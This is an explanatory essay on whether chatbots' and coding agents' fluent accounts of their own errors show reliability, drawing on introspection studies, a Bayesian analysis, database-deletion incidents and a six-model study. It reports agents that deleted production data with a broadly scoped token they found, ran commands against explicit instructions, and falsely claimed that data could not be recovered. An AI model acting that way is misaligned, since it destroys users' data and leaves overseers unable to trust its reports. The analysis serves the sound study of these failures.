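# Is a Model's Fluent Explanation of Its Past Errors Evidence of Reliability?

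## When an explanation of an error counts as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and they make mistakes. When a user points one out, the chatbot usually apologizes and gives a clear description of what went wrong. An *account* is what a model says, after an error, about what it did wrong and why. Its *fluency* is how clear, specific, coherent and well phrased it is, whether or not it is true. *Reliability* is how often the model gets a given kind of task right over many attempts. The question is whether a fluent account is evidence about the model's reliability or mainly shows that the model writes well.

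Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many days lie between 14 March and 2 June, and it answers 81. The user objects that a calendar gives 80. The chatbot apologises, accepts the blame, and gives the corrected figure. It explains that it counted both the first and the last day when the user wanted only the gap between them, and says it will watch the endpoints in future. The explanation is specific and the arithmetic works, since counting both ends does give 81. But treating April as a month of 31 days also gives 81, and the conversation doesn't show which mistake the model made, or whether it did any counting at all.

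Real accounts are just as polished. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) quotes a 2024 exchange in which a user asked Google's Gemini why it had made a fictional surgeon a man, and Gemini attributed the choice to "a subconscious bias on my part". Another user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and understood the frustration, then asked what the topic had been.

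### How a chatbot produces an account

The network takes in the whole transcript so far as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the transcript, and the network runs again. After the user writes that 81 is wrong, the same network continues the transcript by the same procedure. The transcript now contains a question, an answer and a complaint, and an apology with a reason very naturally follows.

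When a model explains a past error, it has only the text of the conversation and the activations it computes from that text. It has no separate log of what caused the error. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A conversation is continuous because each new request includes the earlier messages.

Those activations could matter, though. When the model processes its own wrong answer as part of the transcript, it has access to much the same internal states that led to the answer, and later tokens can draw on them. These states may contain some trace of the cause, but the model may not use it when explaining the error. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that an explanation comes from a further pass through the network, conditioned on the answer already given. That pass may reuse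 the computation behind the answer, or it may construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, mostly out of the user's sight, and this reasoning is the closest thing to a record of how an error happened. Whether the model can still read it when the user complains depends on the product. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which questions and answers carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. OpenAI's newer page describes a setting that lets supported models read earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all previous turns by default, while for older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the system removes it. Switching models mid-conversation can also lose the reasoning. If a user moves from Claude Fable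 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 and then asks why the earlier answer was wrong, the explanation comes from a different network that doesn't have the original reasoning.

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know about without observing your own behaviour but others have to infer. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything comparable. The same paper recounts an experiment in which models reported their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. The reports followed the style of the text rather than the setting, and a different model reading the same text could infer the temperature just as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict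 labels that researchers derive from the models' own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, or dispositions to respond one way or another, although the skill does not transfer easily between tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results mixed.

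The experiment closest to the case of an error is in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but also inserted a pattern representing bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on internal states that preceded the output, which is the kind of access a true account of an error would need. But in a related test, the best models detected an inserted concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable". Newer models may do better. For now, a model can sometimes draw on the causes of what it wrote, but a reader can't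 tell whether it did so in any one account.

### Four claims that an account may seem to support

The chatbot with the calendar problem appears to have established four separate claims, each of which needs its own observation: that its account of what happened is true, that it has identified the real cause, that it will do better next time, and that it is generally a reliable source on such matters.

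An explanation's description of what happened is the easiest part to check. The transcript shows that the model answered 81, and a calendar shows that the correct answer is 80. If a model has taken actions, such as editing files, a reader can check its description against the logs.

To test whether an explanation identifies the real cause of an error, someone has to change the supposed cause and see if the error changes with it. If the chatbot overcounts days because it includes both end dates, it should also be a day over on an interval wholly inside March. If it overcounts because it gives April 31 days, it should get March right and go wrong whenever an interval crosses the end of April. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies the factors that produced the output. A sincere-sounding explanation that does not describe the real cause is called a *confabulation*, a term psychologists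 first applied to people.

Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in 1.8% of items or fewer. The experiments don't show whether the models used the planted sentence without mentioning it when they generated their explanations. Either way, a reader of these explanations would almost never have learned what drove the answers.

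Testing the third claim, that the model will do better next time, requires new questions of the same kind and a comparison with answers given without the explanation. A model that has just explained its error carefully may do well on the next interval, but it might have done equally well after just "the answer is 80". The explanation stays in the transcript and can influence later answers in the same conversation. It is normally absent from a new conversation, and the exchange has not changed the network's weights, so a promise to watch the endpoints in future normally has no effect beyond the conversation in which it was made.

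A model may correctly diagnose a problem without knowing how to fix it, and it may also improve a result while giving the wrong reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) found both on two engineering tasks where the model's actions and reasons could be checked against measurements. When the model tuned a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, 72% of its actions improved the outcome, but its stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. When it adjusted the settings that govern how a neural network trains, 90% of its reasons held up, but only 60% of its actions helped. In one run it correctly diagnosed unstable training, applied a standard remedy, and made the validation loss worse, from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori allows an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points on the scores for reasons, and the explanations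 concerned compilers and training runs, not the model's own inner workings.

General reliability is the broadest claim and the furthest from the evidence. Testing it requires giving the model many tasks of the relevant kind, chosen without regard to whether it failed them, and counting its errors. A single error with its explanation is a sample of one, and it drew attention only because it was a failure.

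Accounts often also include a statement of confidence ("I am now certain that it is 80"), which can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

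### How much an account should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so an observation with that ratio is not evidence for or against the claim.

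The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the user, having seen the mistake about the dates, still thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the chatbot is reliable at date arithmetic. Suppose also that a reliable model explains an error fluently with probability 0.95, and an unreliable one with probability 0.90. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.06, so a fluent explanation raises the odds that the chatbot is reliable from 2.33 to 2.46, and the probability from 0.70 to 0.71.

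Now suppose the user ignores the explanation and gives the model a repeat test, a new question of the same kind. Reliable models pass with probability 0.95 and other models with probability 0.50. A pass is therefore 1.9 times as likely from a reliable model, so it raises the odds that the model is reliable to 4.43 to 1, a probability of 0.82.

| Evidence | Probability if reliable | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.70 |
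|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent account | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| No fluent account | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Passes repeat test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| Fails repeat test | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

It would take about twelve fluent accounts to raise the user's confidence as much as one passed test, even if the accounts were independent, which accounts from a single model are not. A garbled account would halve the odds that the model is reliable, but on these numbers the user would see one only about 6 or 7 times in 100.

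A fluent explanation is weak evidence of reliability whenever reliable and unreliable models both nearly always produce one. If both do so at least 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.90, or about 1.11, whatever the exact rates. At 99% the limit is about 1.01, and the ratio approaches 1 as fluency becomes universal. Contrition already seems nearly universal. In Lee's (2026) study of six models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, only 4 of 603 explanations blamed anything external, and the most self-critical model was the least accurate.

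This argument is about fluency, so the *content* of an explanation could still be better evidence. If reliable models find the true cause of their errors more often than unreliable ones do, a correct diagnosis has a likelihood ratio above 1. But the reader cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct from how well it reads, and has to check it by running the code or trying the other months.

### The argument from human experts

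People have decent grounds for taking a good explanation as a sign of competence. Suppose a mechanic returns a car that still stalls, looks again, and says that the fuel pump had been fine and a cracked hose was letting in air. Most customers would trust that mechanic more than one who shrugs. Among people, the likelihood ratio of a precise diagnosis is probably well above 1, because the knowledge needed to say exactly what went wrong is largely the knowledge needed to do the job. A precise diagnosis is also hard to fake, because a bluffer would have to learn a good deal about engines to invent a convincing one, and would become more competent in the process.

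Economists call something of this kind a costly signal. It carries information because it is easier for able people to produce than for others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures what happened to one such signal when language models made it easy for anyone to produce. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for small jobs, workers apply for coding work with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to pay for tailoring because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers they hired. Among proposals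 written with the platform's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort. The likelihood ratio of a well-tailored proposal fell towards 1 because anyone could now produce one, though a proposal is not an account of an error.

A language model's account starts out in that position. The title phrase of Mishra's *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) comes from Andrew Maynard, who uses it for chatbot features that are genuine but lack the meaning they would have in a person. The model's fluency is genuine, but it takes the model almost no effort and is much the same whether the content is accurate or nonsense. Training that rewards persuasive answers could further weaken the connection between fluency and accuracy.

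Explaining an error and avoiding it may also be less closely linked in a model than in the mechanic. A model has read many descriptions of off-by-one errors and can write another without being good at avoiding them. It is also unclear whether the model has anything like the mechanic's memory of the first repair, for the reasons given earlier about activations and discarded reasoning. People also sincerely misreport the causes of their own choices, but a mechanic who has found the cracked hose will usually remember it when the next car comes in, while a chatbot usually won't remember an earlier error in a new conversation.

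A person's admission of a mistake is informative because people tend not to admit mistakes they didn't make. Mishra showed Claude a version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, a drawing in which two equal circles look unequal, but altered it so that one circle really was larger. Claude correctly said that the circles differed. When Mishra asked whether this wasn't the well-known illusion, Claude apologised and said they were the same size. This is a single anecdote, but if a user can get an apology as easily for a right answer as for a wrong one, the apology doesn't help show which answers were wrong.

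Chatbots need not behave that way. Magnus and colleagues argue that present chatbots cannot really apologise, but they allow that a more capable system's apologies might convey something useful about the world. That system would have to apologise more profusely for graver mistakes and stand by its answer when it had made none.

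## Coding agents that deleted data and explained why

The chatbot that miscounted the days to 2 June did no harm, and anyone with a calendar could catch the mistake. A *coding agent* can do real damage because it is a language model connected to tools, and some of the text it produces runs as commands that can edit files, call other companies' services or wipe a database. Since 2025, several coding agents have deleted data that people needed and then written apologetic accounts of what they had done. Commands leave records, so anyone who can see those records can check much of what the agent wrote.

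### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what the agent did on Friday 24 April.

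The agent was working on a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a *token*, a string of characters that works as a key to Railway's *API*, the interface through which programs send requests. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

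The agent then sent a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one with the customers' data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It first quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals with a swear word, and added "that's exactly what I did". It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether the volume was shared across environments, and that it had not read Railway's documentation. It then quoted a second rule, against running destructive commands in git (the program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. It acknowledged that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. It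 ended with a list of four failings under the words "I violated every principle I was given".

Crane treated this as testimony against Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. "This is the agent on the record, in writing," he wrote. He was just as angry with Railway, which still could not tell him, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was spending Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

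Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on the Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it was restored 30 minutes after the two men made contact. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the old API route had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Tom's Hardware described the restoration as apparently complete and said it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

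The agent's account was wrong to call the deletion of a database volume the most "irreversible" action possible, because Railway reversed it. The mistake was somewhat understandable, since Crane believed the same thing and Railway's documentation, which he quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume and posted on Railway's help forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

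### Replit's false claim about recovery

Nine months earlier, another agent had made a less excusable false claim about data recovery. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted its production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to a SaaStr article, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

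In an exchange quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it said it had. His question already contained most of the admission. The agent added the number of records and the command it had run, `npm run db:push`, both of which he could check. It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which nobody could check. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of what it had done, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

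The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit can roll a project back to an earlier saved state, but according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, the agent said that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The correct answer was public at the time. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which lists database changes among what a rollback reverts. In May 2025, Replit had announced checkpoint previews and a feature called "time travel" (Replit, 2025). Neon, whose database technology powers the feature, described each checkpoint as holding both code and data.

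Lemkin called the claim a lie. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a different explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent now had direct access to the full documentation. Outsiders can't settle what happened inside the model, partly because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish all his prompts. But Masad's explanation doesn't require any intention to deceive, because a model that lacks the documentation will often still answer questions about it confidently.

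The agent wrote the true sentences and the false one in the same assured tone. If anything, its admission that it had destroyed months of work made the false claim easier to believe, because it made the agent seem candid. According to SaaStr, the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong.

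### Which sentences explain the deletion

The PocketOS account is better than Replit's. It is specific, most of it is probably true, and it reads like the work of an engineer who understood the mistake. These qualities don't show how much of the account explains the deletion. The table sorts the account's main statements by what could be used to check them.

| What the agent wrote, in short | What could check it | What it adds to an explanation |
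|---|---|---|
| Crane never asked for a deletion | The conversation before the deletion | Rules out a bad instruction |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | The log of its commands | Identifies a skipped step, but not why the agent skipped it |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The log of pages and files it opened | Identifies a skipped step, but not why the agent skipped it |
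| Deleting a volume is irreversible | Railway's backups | Nothing, and Railway did reverse it |
| It guessed that the deletion would stay within staging | Nothing in the logs | Would explain a good deal if true |
| It wanted to "fix" the credential mismatch | The logs show the order of events, but not the purpose | A plausible motive |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing in the logs | Fits almost any mistake |
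| It broke the rule against guessing | The agent's instructions | Restates the rule |
| It broke the rule against destructive git commands | The agent's instructions | Restates a rule that did not strictly apply |
| It violated every principle it had | The agent's full instructions | An exaggeration |

The agent's most useful statements are those that can be checked against logs. Crane or Cursor could go through the session to see whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Readers of Crane's post can't check this, because he published the final command and the agent's account but not the full log. Even if the statements are all true, they only describe what the agent failed to do. Agents skip many checks in any session, usually without harm, and the statements don't explain why this agent skipped one before a deletion.

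The guess about staging comes closest to explaining that. If the agent believed that nothing outside the test copy was at risk, deleting a volume was careless but made some sense. But once Crane had told the agent that it had destroyed production data during a staging task, "I thought it would only affect staging" was the obvious thing to write, whether or not the agent had assumed this beforehand. The agent's reasoning from before the command, if Cursor kept it, would be better evidence, but Crane quotes none. Without it, someone would have to rerun the agent from the same point, tell it that the volume held production data, and see whether it still sent the request.

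The agent wrote as if it had targeted a staging volume that might turn out to be shared with production, but Abdelwahab calls it a production volume. Perhaps both environments used the same storage, or perhaps the agent picked up the wrong identifier. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab establishes which happened, and the two possibilities call for different fixes.

The agent's statements about rules made the headlines, but they explain the least. Crane notes that the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* also treats the capitalised lines as instructions the agent had received. If so, they were probably still part of the text the model was continuing when Crane asked his question, so it could compare them with the deletion as any other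 reader could. The rule against guessing was in place before the deletion and did not prevent it, and the agent's account doesn't explain why.

One of the rules was about git commands, so it didn't cover the request the agent had sent to a hosting company. The agent wrote only afterwards that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push", a git operation that can overwrite other people's work. This gap may have contributed to the failure, but the agent did not raise that possibility. An agent that can state a rule may also still break it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

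The agent's account omitted that it had searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it for a purpose the token's owner had never intended. Someone who took the account as a complete diagnosis would tell the agent to verify more and guess less, which its instructions already required, and would leave the token in that file.

### The causes that people found

Crane and Railway agree on little about blame, but both looked for causes in the setup around the agent, starting with the token. Abdelwahab explains that it had access to the whole account, the widest access Railway offers, while a narrower kind of token can be limited to one project and one environment. If the token had covered only staging, a request to delete a production volume should have failed, whatever the agent had guessed.

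The next cause was the older API route that the agent used, which deleted volumes immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API route and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself and for backups stored well away from the data they protect. He argued that rules in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", so the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

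Changing any one of these causes would have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful, which isn't true of the agent's sentences about rules. The forum thread from 13 April also supports this, since that customer lost a production volume through the same command and described the mistake as their own. The API would have carried out the request no matter who or what sent it.

Fortune (2026) describes a case with a similar cause. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent destroyed the live site and a database holding years of course material. Fortune traces the loss to a minor error in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real systems from the duplicates it was supposed to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff and wrote that he had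 "over-relied on the AI agent".

People's explanations are not impartial either, and here Crane had to answer to customers while Railway had a product to defend. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, whereas Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds and concedes only that the steps for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". But records of what Railway's system offered at the time can resolve this dispute.

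The setup explains why one bad decision could do so much damage, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why the model chose to delete the volume. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. Abdelwahab remarks that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, which would account equally well for an agent that had left the volume alone. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed root-cause investigations of agent incidents, which could identify causes without relying on the agent's own account.

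### What incident reports leave out

More cases have followed the same pattern. The accountants' body ICAEW lists one from February 2026, in which the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. In another case, a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as writing, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," which is another claim about motive that no log could confirm.

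A series of incidents like this can't show how often coding agents fail, because no one has published the number of sessions in which agents had the same powers and deleted nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent destroys important data in 1 session out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of 1,000,000. If people use the second agent a hundred times as much, both will produce about the same number of incidents and articles.

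The reports are also poor evidence about the agents' explanations. An agent that wipes a database and then writes something flat or garbled makes a weaker story, and several of these headlines quote the apology, so we can't tell from the published cases how often failing agents produce a contrite account. To find out whether a good explanation predicts better work afterwards, a researcher would need to compare later errors between agents that explained their failures well and agents that explained them badly. News reports supply only examples of the first group, with no count of later errors. Railway and Replit also changed their systems within days, so if their customers lose less data in future, the new safeguards may be the reason.

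Public accounts of an incident can be out of date even on basic facts, such as whether the data was recovered. Crane's original post, which reported the loss of three months of reservations, had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about the recovery. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" in its AI-generated summary, although Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered.

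## Six models asked to explain a wrong guess

Unlike news reports about deleted databases, Brianne Lee's 2026 study of six models includes an error rate. Lee gave every model the same harmless task many times, counted the errors and collected the explanations. As mentioned earlier, the models rarely blamed anything but themselves.

In 2025, three community college students, aged 17, 28 and 45, handwrote answers to an extra-credit question on their biology final: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old's answer is formal and hedged, so anyone who judges by style is likely to take it for an adult's. Lee built the study around that mistake.

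### The guesses

Lee gave the three answers to Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o from 2024. In the basic version, which Lee calls blind, the model also received three labels, each with an age and a gender. It had to match each label to a different answer and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Five other versions changed the framing or the kind of response required. After the blind version and two of the others, Lee told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. In all, Lee ran 1,081 sessions, each a new conversation with no memory of the others, and scored 3,225 responses.

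| Model | Blind accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right | Explanations with a word for stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 68% | +0.12 | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88% | −0.14 | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62% | −0.02 | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 85% | −0.27 | 2 of 114 (2%) |
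| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 | 68 of 114 (60%) |

The confidence figures and correlations cover all four versions of the matching task, and the explanations come from three of them.

Random matching would get a third of the answers right on average, so the bottom three models did about as well as chance or worse. One text probably accounts for most of this. Models matched the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in up to 90% of trials, and because the matching is one to one, each such mistake causes a second. A model that made this mistake 90% of the time and otherwise matched at random would score about 22%, close to what DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored. The accuracy ranking therefore mostly reflects how often each model mismatched that one text.

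The scores also changed considerably with the wording. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final, which was true, Claude's score fell from 94% to 69%. A sentence about audience awareness (the habit of adapting one's style to the reader) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% and Claude's to 100%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. A neutral label did not change Claude's score but raised GPT-4o's from 25% to 46%, which Lee does not try to explain. When the models had to estimate ages without labels, Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek never came within three years of the correct age. Claude did so 26% of the time and Gemini 33%, so some of their success at matching came from ruling out the other two labels.

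Stated confidence was little help in picking out the right guesses. In the blind version, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and claimed 64% confidence on average, but it was no more confident when it was right. It comes close to the model described at the start, which is calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek's confidence hardly varied, so any correlation with accuracy would be hard to detect. In another version, Lee asked the models to divide their probability among the three labels. DeepSeek spread it more widely than a confidence of 88% would suggest, but gave the true label only 25% on average, less than an even split would have given it.

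### What the models wrote after the reveal

Lee searched 603 explanations for fixed word patterns, including the stem "stereotyp-" (as in "stereotype" and "stereotyping"). The stem appeared in 68 of DeepSeek's 114 explanations and in fewer than a fifth of any other model's. In the passages Lee read, DeepSeek was writing about its own reasoning. For instance, it wrote that it had treated enthusiasm for sports and a grammar slip as signs of a teenager.

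By ordinary standards this is a good diagnosis. It points to particular cues in the texts and to the general fault behind them, and a teacher who heard it from a trainee examiner would probably be reassured. Yet in the blind version DeepSeek had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23%, and the highest mean confidence, 88%. (The lead in confidence is fragile. Across all the matching versions, Gemini's average was 88.3% to DeepSeek's 88.0%, and Gemini was right about three times as often.)

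Lee concludes that how well a model explains its errors does not indicate how well it judges, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its guess. DeepSeek had no chance to learn from its explanations, since every session started with no memory of earlier ones, and Lee does not claim that it failed to.

### One model out of six

DeepSeek is a clear counterexample to the idea that a model that can name its own bias must be good at avoiding it. This one case doesn't show whether self-diagnosis and accuracy are unrelated across models in general. The table allows a rough check of that, though the calculation is not Lee's.

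A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things. It is +1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have little to do with each other. For *n* models it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Ranked by blind accuracy, the models are Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok, GPT-4o, DeepSeek. Ranked by how often they used a word for stereotyping, they are DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok, GPT-4o. The squared rank differences add up to 32, which gives a rank correlation of 0.09, close to zero. DeepSeek accounts for 25 of the 32 because it is last in the first ranking and first in the second. Without DeepSeek, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.90. That correlation would be 1 if Claude had used such a word in one more explanation, because Claude and Gemini are half a percentage point apart.

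The same thing happens with likelihood ratios. If we count the top three models as reliable at this task and the bottom three as unreliable, the reliable ones used a word for stereotyping in 17% of their explanations on average, and the unreliable ones in 22%. That ratio of about 0.8 would make the word slight evidence against reliability. Without DeepSeek, the unreliable average drops to 3% and the ratio rises to about 5.6, which makes the word fairly good evidence for reliability. OpenAI's two models fit the result without DeepSeek, since the newer one was more accurate than GPT-4o and mentioned stereotyping more often.

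None of this establishes that better self-diagnosis goes with better judgement. A pattern that appears only after excluding the one model that doesn't fit is weak evidence, and with five models, 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation of 0.90 or more by chance. But six models can't establish the opposite either. DeepSeek shows that articulate self-diagnosis and accuracy don't always go together, but one or two more models could push the overall correlation either way.

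Studies that tested more models and measured diagnosis more strictly disagree with each other. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced one step in each of thousands of how-to guides with a step from another guide and asked models to find it. Ranking 14 configurations of 12 models by how often they found the wrong step gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often their own plans were valid, with a correlation of 0.93. But two versions of one small model, Qwen3 4B, found the wrong step equally often, about half the time, while one wrote valid plans 57% of the time and the other 11%.

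Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, planted errors in worked solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. All 13 models located at least 90% of the errors, although their accuracy in solving the problems themselves ranged from 64.5% to 97%. Success at finding the errors therefore can't help anyone choose between the models. In both studies, the models diagnosed faults in work that wasn't their own, and researchers could score the diagnosis against a known answer.

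### What the word count measures

Lee's measure of diagnosis is much cruder, because it depends on whether an explanation contains the word "stereotype". A vague apology containing the word would have scored, but "I assumed formal prose meant an older writer" would not have, even though it identifies the trap exactly. Lee notes that the count can't separate self-blame from other uses of the word, and no second person coded the explanations independently.

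The count may also reflect a habit of phrasing rather than insight. Perhaps DeepSeek tends to write "stereotyping" when someone corrects it about people. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and no other model did so once. Models differ consistently in wording. Sun, Yin and colleagues found in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) that a trained classifier could tell which of five models had written a text 97.1% of the time, and that shuffling the words of each text barely lowered its accuracy.

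Another difficulty is that a model that makes more mistakes has more of them to explain. If DeepSeek really did go by stereotypes in most of its sessions, then an honest explanation would say so in most of them, and the high count would be a result of its low accuracy. Its explanations would then be true, even though its judgements were bad. Low accuracy can't fully explain the count, because Grok and GPT-4o also got something wrong in most of their sessions and hardly ever used the word. But the rate per session still depends on both how often a model errs and how well it explains its errors.

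Lee collected explanations after right guesses as well as wrong ones. Claude's accuracy implies that it made a mistake in only about 14 to 20 of its 96 explained sessions, and it used a word for stereotyping in 18 of the 96. If nearly all of those 18 sessions included a mistake, Claude named the bias almost every time it erred, while DeepSeek can have done so in at most three-quarters of its sessions with a mistake. If most of the 18 had no mistake, Claude was writing about stereotypes it had avoided or apologising for mistakes it hadn't made. The published counts fit either possibility, but Lee has released the raw outputs, so anyone could split the explanations by whether the guess was right.

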